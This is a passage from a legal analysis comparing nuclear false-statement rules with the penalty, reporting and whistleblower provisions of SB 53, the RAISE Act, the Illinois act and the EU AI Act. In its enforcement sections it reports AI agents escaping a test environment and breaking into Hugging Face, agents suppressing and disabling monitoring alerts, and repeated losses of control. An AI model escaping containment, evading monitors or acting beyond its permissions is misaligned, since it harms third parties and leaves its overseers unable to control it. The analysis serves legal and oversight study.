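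| Internal records | Must be complete and accurate if the NRC requires them | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban, but open to an auditor from 2028 | Outside the rule until an authority requests them |
| Duty to volunteer new information | Anything the company recognises as significant, within two working days | Listed items only; safety incidents within 15 days | Listed items only; safety incidents within 72 hours | Listed items only; safety incidents within 72 hours | Listed items only, such as serious incidents |
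| Fault standard | None | Similar to negligence, because of the good-faith exception | As in California | As in California | Intent or negligence for models; not specified for systems |
| Maximum penalty | $372,240 per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | For most companies, the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million (models) or of 1% and €7.5 million (systems) |
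| Power over a licence | The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke it | No licence | No licence, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | As in New York | No licence, but the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases |

### Internal records

Several of the NRC's recent cases concerned false internal records, which the state prohibitions do not cover. At the Hatch plant, a technician falsified radiation surveys, and the NRC cited the company. If an engineer at an AI company invented a test log, the company would not violate SB 53's ban until it made a statement based on the log. Even then, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company if its managers had no reason to doubt the engineer.

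SB 53 contains a small record-keeping duty. Under the text on Public.Law, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The section does not require the developer to keep its test logs, and it does not make an inaccurate log a violation in itself.

Illinois comes closer to the nuclear approach. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements. A developer that lied to its auditor about following its framework would also violate the ban on false statements,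 which applies no matter who receives the statement. But the Act still doesn't require the developer's underlying records to be accurate, so an invented log that the auditor believed would not itself break the law.

### New information about a danger

The gap is wider for dangers that a company discovers after release. If a developer's researchers found a new way to get real help with a dangerous virus from a released model, a rule like section 50.9(b) would require the company to tell its regulator within two working days of recognising the danger, even if nobody had been hurt.

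The state laws would probably not require a report. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits to four kinds of event:

- theft of the model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
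- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An alarming test result fits none of these. The company might have to disclose it when it next released a substantially modified version of the model, which could be months later.

New York could narrow this gap without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, which would arguably include a duty to report dangerous test results. A developer could object that the Act's examples, such as sending the office a copy of the framework, are less demanding.

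### An honest mistake about a safety test

One case illustrates the differences. A large developer's framework requires ten safety tests on each model before release. The company states in its system card that it ran all ten on the released model, but it ran the biology test on a version three weeks older because an automated script loaded the wrong file. The company had a sensible procedure for catching such errors, but the procedure didn't catch this one.

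The closest nuclear equivalent is a utility that tells the NRC it tested the design of all ten valves it just installed, when for one valve it tested only an earlier version. The utility has violated section 50.9(a) if the error is material, which it almost certainly is, because a reviewer should know that nobody tested one of the installed designs. If the utility corrects the error early enough, the NRC will probably take no action. Even a Level III violation would normally bring no fine if the utility has a clean record and fixes the problem well. The NRC could also cite the utility separately for the missed test.

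In California, the Attorney General would have to show that the system card was *materially* false. That might depend on what the developer changed in the three weeks between the two versions. The error may not matter if the developer only corrected the model's grammar, but it matters a great deal if the developer trained the model on thousands of biology papers. Either way, the good-faith exception should protect the developer, because it was honest and had taken reasonable care.

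But the exception does not cover the missed test. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the honest developer would owe nothing for its false statement but could owe up to $1 million for failing to comply with its framework.

New York's law leads to the same result. Illinois's law is less clear in its first year. The duty to have a framework and comply with it begins in January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. But the penalty section takes effect a year earlier and covers a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". In 2027, the Attorney General could try to penalize a developer for violating a framework written for California, and the developer would reply that Illinois did not yet require compliance.

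In the EU, the system card alone would not violate the rule on incorrect information, because it is not a reply to a request. The Commission could ask which version the company tested. If the company repeated its mistake, its answer would be incorrect, but under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a fine requires intent or negligence. The same condition would apply to a fine for failing to evaluate the released model properly.

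So the nuclear rule is the only one that the honest statement itself clearly violates, and the likely fine for it is zero.

### The same claim, made carelessly or knowingly

Now change one fact. The test log showed the older version number, and nobody at the company read it before publishing the system card.

Under the nuclear rule, the utility has committed the same violation as before. Ordinary carelessness does not normally change the severity level, although the NRC may treat an error more severely if the company had clear opportunities to notice it. The level rises if a company official showed careless disregard. A Level III violation would then become Level II, and the base penalty for a reactor company would rise from $180,000 to $288,000 at 2025 rates.

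Carelessness makes a larger difference under the state laws, because a careless company loses the good-faith exception. In California it could owe up to $1 million for the false statement and another $1 million for breaching its framework, since the statute lists the two separately. In New York the total could reach $4 million if a court treated the second violation as "subsequent". In the EU, negligence is enough for a fine if the false claim was in a reply to the Commission.

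In a worse case, the head of safety knew about the older version and approved the claim anyway to avoid delaying the launch. Under nuclear law, the violation would then be much more serious, probably Level II or even Level I. The NRC may call the claim a material false statement and, because the violation was wilful, can issue an order that takes effect before any hearing. Federal prosecutors may also bring charges.

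The maximum penalties under the state laws are the same for a deliberate lie as for a careless answer, although the Attorney General could ask for an amount closer to the limit for a lie. The EU's maximum is also the same for both, but a deliberate lie should lead to a larger fine.

### If the developer says nothing

In the last version, the developer releases the model and publishes nothing about its tests. It has not violated the states' ban on false statements, because it has made no statement. But it has broken another rule by not publishing the required summary of its risk assessments. In California, it could owe up to $1 million for the missing summary and up to $1 million for the missed test.

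A subtler company might give the biology test result in its summary without saying which version of the model it applied to. Most readers would assume the result described the model they could use, so the summary would probably be misleading.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can lawfully stay silent about its tests. SB 53 requires it to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not a summary of its risk assessments.

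A utility that says nothing violates section 50.9(a) if a test record that the NRC requires it to keep wrongly lists the new valve. It violates section 50.9(b) if it recognised that the mix-up was significant for safety and did not report it within two working days. If no required record was wrong and nobody at the company recognised that the mix-up was significant for safety, the utility has violated neither paragraph.

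In the EU, a provider that says nothing about its tests cannot break the rule on wrong information until the Commission asks about them. If it then ignores the request, it faces the same maximum fine as for a false answer.

### Penalties as a share of revenue

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $2.28 million an hour ($20 billion divided by 8,760 hours). The table compares the maximum penalties with this hourly revenue and, for the EU's percentages, assumes that the company reports its turnover in dollars.

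| Maximum penalty | Calculation | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, one violation for one day | $372,240 ÷ $20 billion | 0.0019% | 10 minutes |
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million ÷ $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million ÷ $20 billion | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| NRC, one violation for 30 days | 30 × $372,240 = $11.2 million | 0.056% | 5 hours |
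| EU, wrong answer about a system | 1% × $20 billion = $200 million | 1% | 3.7 days |
| EU, wrong answer about a model | 3% × $20 billion = $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the agency's daily limit on fines. The penalty regulation on eCFR counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so the maximum total passes California's limit on the third day. In practice, the NRC rarely imposes fines that large, and its staff must consult the Commission before proposing a daily fine.

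The EU's maximum fine for a false answer about a model is 600 times California's maximum for a false statement. Actual fines may be far lower, but even 5% of the EU maximum, the share General Electric paid in its merger case, would be 30 times California's maximum.

A $1 million limit on penalties may be too low to deter a company from lying. If repeating the biology test would delay the launch by a week, and the new model would add 5% to the company's revenue, the delay would cost about $19 million ($20 billion × 5% ÷ 52). A company that considered only this cost and the penalties would skip the test and lie, even if it were certain to pay California's maximum for both. But it might also lose customers and investors if the truth came out, and those losses could easily be larger than the penalties.

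### The power to stop a company operating

The NRC's fines are also small for a large company, but the agency can order a plant to shut down. A nuclear plant with $400 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million a day, roughly three times the maximum daily fine. A shutdown would cost the owner all of that revenue each day, plus the expense of maintaining an idle reactor. A licensee deciding whether to admit a mistake has to consider that risk as well as the fine.

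New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement is closer to a business registration than to a licence. Neither Act expressly lets the agency refuse a statement because a model is dangerous or the developer has lied about its tests, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

The federal government has shown it can interrupt access to a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a directive of 12 June 2026 that used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That power does not depend on whether a developer has told the truth, and state attorneys general do not have it.

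### Does the reason for the nuclear rule apply to AI?

The best argument for the comparison is that nuclear and AI regulators both depend on what companies know, and AI regulators may depend on it even more. The NRC has its own engineers and inspectors, while SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a developer. CSIS observes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources and expertise to keep developing larger and more capable models. A regulator that cannot repeat a company's test has a greater need for an honest report of it. On this argument, AI developers' duty should be at least as broad as the nuclear one.

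Federal testing reduces this dependence somewhat. Five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release. A developer that lied to the centre about something material could be committing a crime under the general false-statements law, but one that made a careless mistake would not.

The NRC needs accurate information to decide whether to grant licences and approve changes to plants, and information counts as material if it could influence such a decision. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments but does not decide whether a developer may release a model, so a false summary cannot lead it to approve a release wrongly. This difference matters, but only to a limited extent, because the state also uses the information to respond to emergencies and to decide whether the law needs changing.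 Customers and the public make decisions too, and they are part of the audience that SB 53 protects.

A more serious objection is that "accurate" has a less definite meaning for AI safety claims than for nuclear ones. A reactor's technical requirements can specify how quickly a backup generator must start and how much power it must supply, so an outside engineer can check a utility's report that the generator passed. An AI developer usually chooses its own test, the passing score and how hard to try to make the model misbehave. Two developers could both truthfully report that their models had passed a biology test even if one test was far more demanding than the other.

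The AI laws do little to settle such differences. According to CSIS, the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which matched what the industry already did. The EU's main duties for the most powerful models are "broadly worded", and a voluntary code supplies the detail. CSIS also cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

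Because companies write their own frameworks, they also influence which of their statements count as false. The claim about the ten tests was false because the company said it had tested the released model, as its framework required. If the framework had allowed tests on "a closely related version", the company could have truthfully said it had followed its framework, but the public would have been no safer. New York's law leaves a little less room for vagueness, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law only requires them to describe how they approach it.

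### Facts and forecasts

A good reply to the objection about accuracy is that many safety statements do not depend on unsettled science. A properly kept log can settle whether a developer ran a biology test, on which version of the model, how many attempts it made and how many gave real help. "This model does not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack" is a forecast. Experts could disagree about it for years, even if they had no doubt about which version the developer tested, because it depends on how capable attackers are and what else they can get hold of.

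A broad duty like the nuclear one therefore suits statements of fact better than forecasts. Nuclear law already makes a similar distinction, since the NRC dismissed the North Anna charges that concerned a consultant's sincere and competently researched opinion. A legislature could require test records to be complete and accurate whatever the company's state of mind, and keep a good-faith exception for predictions about risk. None of the three states has done this. Their exception protects an honest error about which model the company tested just as it protects one about the chance of an attack. Illinois does require developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify, which will help most with claims of fact.

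A developer may change a model's filters, standing instructions or weights after a test, and it is not always clear which changes produce a new version. A strict rule would need to define them. Otherwise a company could violate the rule because it disagreed with the regulator about whether a small update mattered.

A duty limited to facts would also leave the public with incomplete information. A developer could accurately report ten easy tests without telling readers whether those tests were enough to show that the model was safe.

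## Have the AI prohibitions been enforced?

As of 5 December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a company under SB 53's ban on false statements or under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February, but no public enforcement action followed. California and several advocacy groups filed separate lawsuits about AI safety in November under an older state law, the Unfair Competition Law. Both suits are less than a month old, and their claims are still allegations.

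| Provision | In force since | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, false statements | 1 January 2026 | No known penalty |
| RAISE Act, false statements | From 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois Act, false statements | From 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (wrong answers about models) | 2 August 2026 | First requests sent in August; no known fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) (wrong answers to national authorities) | 2 August 2025 | No known fine |
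| EU AI Act, Article 75c (wrong answers to the AI Office about systems) | 2 August 2026 | No known fine |

The Attorney General can obtain a penalty under SB 53 only by suing, so a penalty would be hard to miss. An investigation could easily go unnoticed, however, because the Attorney General's office does not confirm or deny investigations. The law is also very new. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described California as still beginning to implement it, with choices to make about how detailed developers' frameworks should be.

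### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates how dangerous a model could be in areas such as cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

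The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards guard against *misalignment*, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

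OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had included this explanation in the system card to clarify the framework.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests, called proxy evaluations, and on the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better tests.

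The critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

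The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on possible investigations. It has not publicly sued OpenAI over the release or cleared it.

The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models used internally at large scale. No authority had made a finding on this.

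### Why a vague promise is hard to call false

A false-statement case over GPT-5.3-Codex would probably concern the phrase "activating the associated safeguards", and which safeguards are "associated" depends on OpenAI's framework. If the framework requires misalignment safeguards for every model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had not put them in place, the phrase was false or at least misleading. If the framework requires them only for models that are also highly autonomous, the phrase could be true. This is a question about what the framework means, so nobody can settle it by examining the model or its test records.

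OpenAI's reading leads to a second uncertainty, because the company cannot measure long-range autonomy definitively. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, which was cautious. But it also treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a definitive test, which was less cautious and meant that, under its reading, it did not have to apply the extra safeguards. A critic could fairly call this inconsistent, but that would not necessarily make OpenAI's statements false.

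To win a false-statement case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that:

- the framework required the safeguards for this model;
- OpenAI had not put them in place;
- the difference was important enough to make the statement materially false or misleading;
- the good-faith exception did not apply, because OpenAI's reading was either dishonest or unreasonable.

The fourth point would be especially difficult. OpenAI explained its reading in the same document as the claim, so a careful reader could see what the company meant. That makes it harder to show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. The state's better argument would be that the reading was unreasonable, and Calvin's view of the wording would support that.

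Regulators could also target OpenAI's reply to the accusation. The company told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so this was arguably also a statement about the framework. But OpenAI would argue that it had expressed an honest legal opinion, and the same ambiguity would help it.

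A charge that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework would avoid the good-faith exception, but a court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. The Attorney General could argue for the same approach here, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have made it clearer. OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract, and that a company should not have to pay a penalty for breaking an unclear rule.

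The clarification could also be a problem for OpenAI. If the framework originally required safeguards for every High model, adding a condition about autonomy changed it. The state could ask whether a passage in one model's system card satisfied SB 53's rule on publishing framework changes.

A more specific promise would avoid most of these arguments. For example, the framework could have promised that OpenAI would run a particular monitor for deceptive behaviour on every model it treated as High in cybersecurity, starting before release. The company's records would then show whether the monitor was running on the release date. If it was not, a statement that OpenAI had activated it would be false and hard to defend.

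The Midas Project's later article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that companies both write the standards and judge their own compliance, and that most of the standards are inadequate. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the first claim, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. It may have done all of this honestly, but an outsider who disagreed had little to check its conclusion against.

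Nolan reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. At $1 million each, one violation for failing to comply with the framework and one for making a false statement would cost it at most $2 million.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The case arose from an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

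In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning it believes them to be true but may not have direct knowledge of each one. OpenAI has not yet had to answer them in court.

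The state alleges that several of OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading. The table lists each one with the facts that seem most directly relevant.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges really happened |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the break-in, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
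| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the break-in days later, when Hugging Face told it |
| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from causing real damage | It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models |

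The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

Other allegations concern events after July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

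The most damaging allegations rest on OpenAI's own admissions. The state says the company itself told the Attorney General's office about the 80 losses of control, so OpenAI will struggle to deny the number. But the number alone does not prove that its assurances were false. Eighty incidents would be more worrying in a few hundred tests than in millions, and they may have ranged from trivial to serious.

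The timing of each assurance also matters. If OpenAI called its test environments secure in 2025 and had no reason to doubt it, a break-in a year later would show that the company was wrong but not that it had lied. Repeating the assurance after dozens of agents had escaped would be much harder to defend. The disclosures in October and November are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before July, although they may help the state show that the danger continues.

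The assurances are also quite general. "Robust" monitoring has no fixed meaning, and OpenAI could argue that its monitoring was robust by industry standards. "Constant oversight" is easier to test, because a court can ask whether anyone was watching during the roughly two and a half days of the break-in.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the company as saying that since July it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. The company said it had also created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases of misalignment.

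OpenAI's openness since July could persuade a judge that the company doesn't need a strict court order, and it counts against the claim that the company hides its problems. It does not show that earlier assurances were true when OpenAI made them. If other labs have had similar problems, OpenAI's conduct may look less unusual, but that would not excuse a false statement about its own precautions.

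### The dispute over subpoenas

The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation that led to the lawsuit. His office sent the company *subpoenas* (legally binding demands for information). The state says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and supplied only some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information.

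The outcome of this dispute could depend on what the subpoenas asked for. A company can lawfully object to a subpoena that is too broad, or withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. If the state asked for every known incident and OpenAI had no valid objection, a few dozen redacted messages would be an inadequate response.

SB 53 would not help the state much here, because a company that openly refuses to hand over a list of incidents has not misled anyone about it. The Attorney General's normal remedy is to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Refusing would be riskier under the EU and nuclear rules, which cover incomplete answers as well as misleading ones.

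### Why the Unfair Competition Law and not SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. A *public nuisance* is something that harms or endangers a community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction cites SB 53, and Boone and Smalley do not mention an SB 53 claim in their reports.

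Even without seeking SB 53's own penalty, California could still argue that OpenAI violated SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. Alleging that OpenAI broke its internal policies is similar to alleging a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a framework, but the introduction does not specify which policies the state means.

Whatever role SB 53 has, the older law gives the state several advantages, starting with a wider choice of remedies. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The state wants civil penalties, but it also wants OpenAI to change its practices under a court order, give up profits from the practices the state calls risky, and return money that people and organisations lost.

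Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation, so California would need 400 violations to reach $1 million, the most it could win for one violation of SB 53. The total can still be large, because courts have sometimes counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants.

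The Unfair Competition Law also covers more statements than SB 53, which applies only to statements made since January 2026 that concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly giving assurances while warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so many of those assurances may be older than SB 53.

A violation is also easier to prove. California courts generally ask whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to show that the company intended to. The law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not automatically a defence.

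The state objects to OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements. SB 53 does not tell developers how secure a test environment must be, so a company could comply while running dangerous tests if its framework allowed them and it described them honestly. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair practices even if nobody lied, and the nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office complained that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

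The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already explained that legislators deliberately wrote the older law in "broad, sweeping language" to cover new kinds of deception as well as familiar ones. States have also used general laws in other cases against OpenAI, including suits by at least eight states over harm to chatbot users.

SB 53 might still have been useful against OpenAI. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that escape their developer's control, so a claim that test environments could keep dangerous models contained arguably concerns the management of that risk. The ban applies to statements about a risk whether or not the harm happens, so it could apply even if, as OpenAI might argue, the July incident came nowhere near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

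California did consider SB 53's separate rule on incident reports but found that the Hugging Face incident fell short of its threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

If California wins under the Unfair Competition Law alone, the court could find OpenAI's assurances deceptive without deciding the main questions about SB 53: what "materially" means, how the good-faith exception works and what makes a statement about a framework false.

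### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for a court order but not money.

The groups allege that the five companies are developing systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control. Like California, they cite the July incident. They also cite reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events in which models acted without human intervention.

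Whereas Bonta alleges in California's suit that OpenAI made its work sound safer than it was, the advocacy groups quote the companies' warnings about danger and argue that the warnings are true. Their examples include a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

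The groups can therefore prove much of their case without showing that anyone lied. A company could have described every risk accurately and still be accused of wrongly taking those risks. If the suit succeeded, it would penalise the companies for conduct they had been fairly open about, and some developers might conclude that it is dangerous to be candid. The groups could respond that a company has less excuse for creating a serious danger if it knows about it.

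As in California's case, the caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, and the introduction does not mention SB 53. The groups describe AI systems that are "already autonomously breaking the law", which suggests they may rely on other laws, such as those against hacking. They could also try to base a claim on SB 53, though it is unsettled whether private plaintiffs can do so.

The groups must first show that they lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. An advocacy group that diverted staff from other projects to deal with AI incidents might qualify, but it could not collect civil penalties, because only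 public prosecutors can seek them under that law.

### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the European Commission gained the enforcement powers that Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their additional duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks.

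Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Since then, a wrong answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

The lack of fines after three months is unsurprising. In the merger cases, Facebook's fine came nearly three years after its first misleading statement, and General Electric's came more than two years after its incorrect filing. If the Commission works at a similar speed here, a fine for a wrong answer sent in autumn 2026 might not come until 2028 or 2029.

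The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

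## How would a regulator find out that a safety statement is false?

A regulator cannot tell from a claim alone whether a company completed a safety test. It needs something to compare the claim with, such as the original test log, a witness or its own test. The NRC can go into a nuclear plant and collect such evidence at any time. Regulators under the state AI laws depend mostly on what developers send them and what employees report, although Illinois will require audits from 2028. The EU can also run its own tests on a model.

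### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC normally stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each nuclear power plant. They are federal employees who work there full time, watching tests, reading logs and walking through the plant. The NRC reassigns them after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the company. Specialists from its regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection.

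Under 10 CFR 50.70, a reactor company must give the NRC's inspectors free office space and the same "immediate unfettered access" to the plant that regular employees have. Plant staff may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The company must also keep the records that inspectors need. If no rule sets a period for keeping a required record, the company must keep it until its licence ends. Test records for equipment important to safety must show who took the data, what the results were and whether they were acceptable, so an inspector who doubts a test knows whom to ask.

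Comparing a record with others can show that it is false. In 1992 the NRC warned companies about workers who had logged plant rounds they never made. Electronic door records showed that some of them had not entered the rooms they claimed to have checked.

Inspectors see only a sample of the work. Resident inspectors were assigned to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but the company's false claims were discovered only after workers found a cavity in the reactor's lid.

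The NRC may also have less capacity to inspect in future. Its budget request for fiscal year 2025 provided for about 2,900 full-time positions. Executive Order 14300 then required it to cut staff as part of a reorganisation, although some functions, such as licensing new reactors, could grow. The order also required the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor oversight programme. With fewer inspectors and fewer required records, the NRC will probably find fewer false statements.

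### Investigators and tips from workers

The NRC's Office of Investigations looks into suspected deliberate wrongdoing. Its agents interview witnesses, collect documents and can refer a case to federal prosecutors. The NRC can issue subpoenas if a company or witness does not cooperate. The office reached a conclusion on wilful wrongdoing in 50 cases in 2024, and Morgan Lewis reported in 2026 that investigations were increasing.

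Some investigations begin with an allegation from a worker. Under 10 CFR 50.7, neither a reactor company nor its contractors may punish an employee for raising a safety concern with the NRC or the employer. An employee who loses their job for doing so has 180 days to complain to the US Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

### What developers send to California

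Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and short reports, but the Act does not let it inspect a developer or demand the original test results. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the form for reporting a critical safety incident covers the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The summaries of internal risk assessments can be just as brief, and a developer can send them on another reasonable schedule instead of every three months.

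Few people can check these documents. The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An official could notice that a confidential summary contradicts a public system card, but an outside researcher could not. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the report will be little help in identifying a developer that lied because the information will be anonymised and combined.

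Redactions can hide a false statement too. Developers can black out published text to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws. They must give reasons where they safely can and keep the original text for five years, but the Act does not assign any official to review it. If a developer blacked out a sentence admitting that it had skipped a test and called the sentence a trade secret, readers could not tell that the label was false.

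The Attorney General could subpoena the original under California's general law on state investigations. But the Attorney General first needs a reason to investigate, and a company can resist or supply very little, as California says OpenAI did. The evidence may also be gone, since developers need not keep their test logs.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Employees are therefore California's best source of information about a false claim. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the Act, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. It also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that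 it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether models can help make biological weapons would probably qualify, but an accountant who notices that the company never paid its outside testers probably would not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

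SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. A materially false safety statement can violate SB 53, so the accountant could report it under the general law. The narrow definition therefore does less harm when a safety statement is false than when an employee knows of a danger that breaks no law.

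Outside testers are in a weaker position, because SB 53's protections cover employees of the developer. Nuclear law protects employees of contractors as well.

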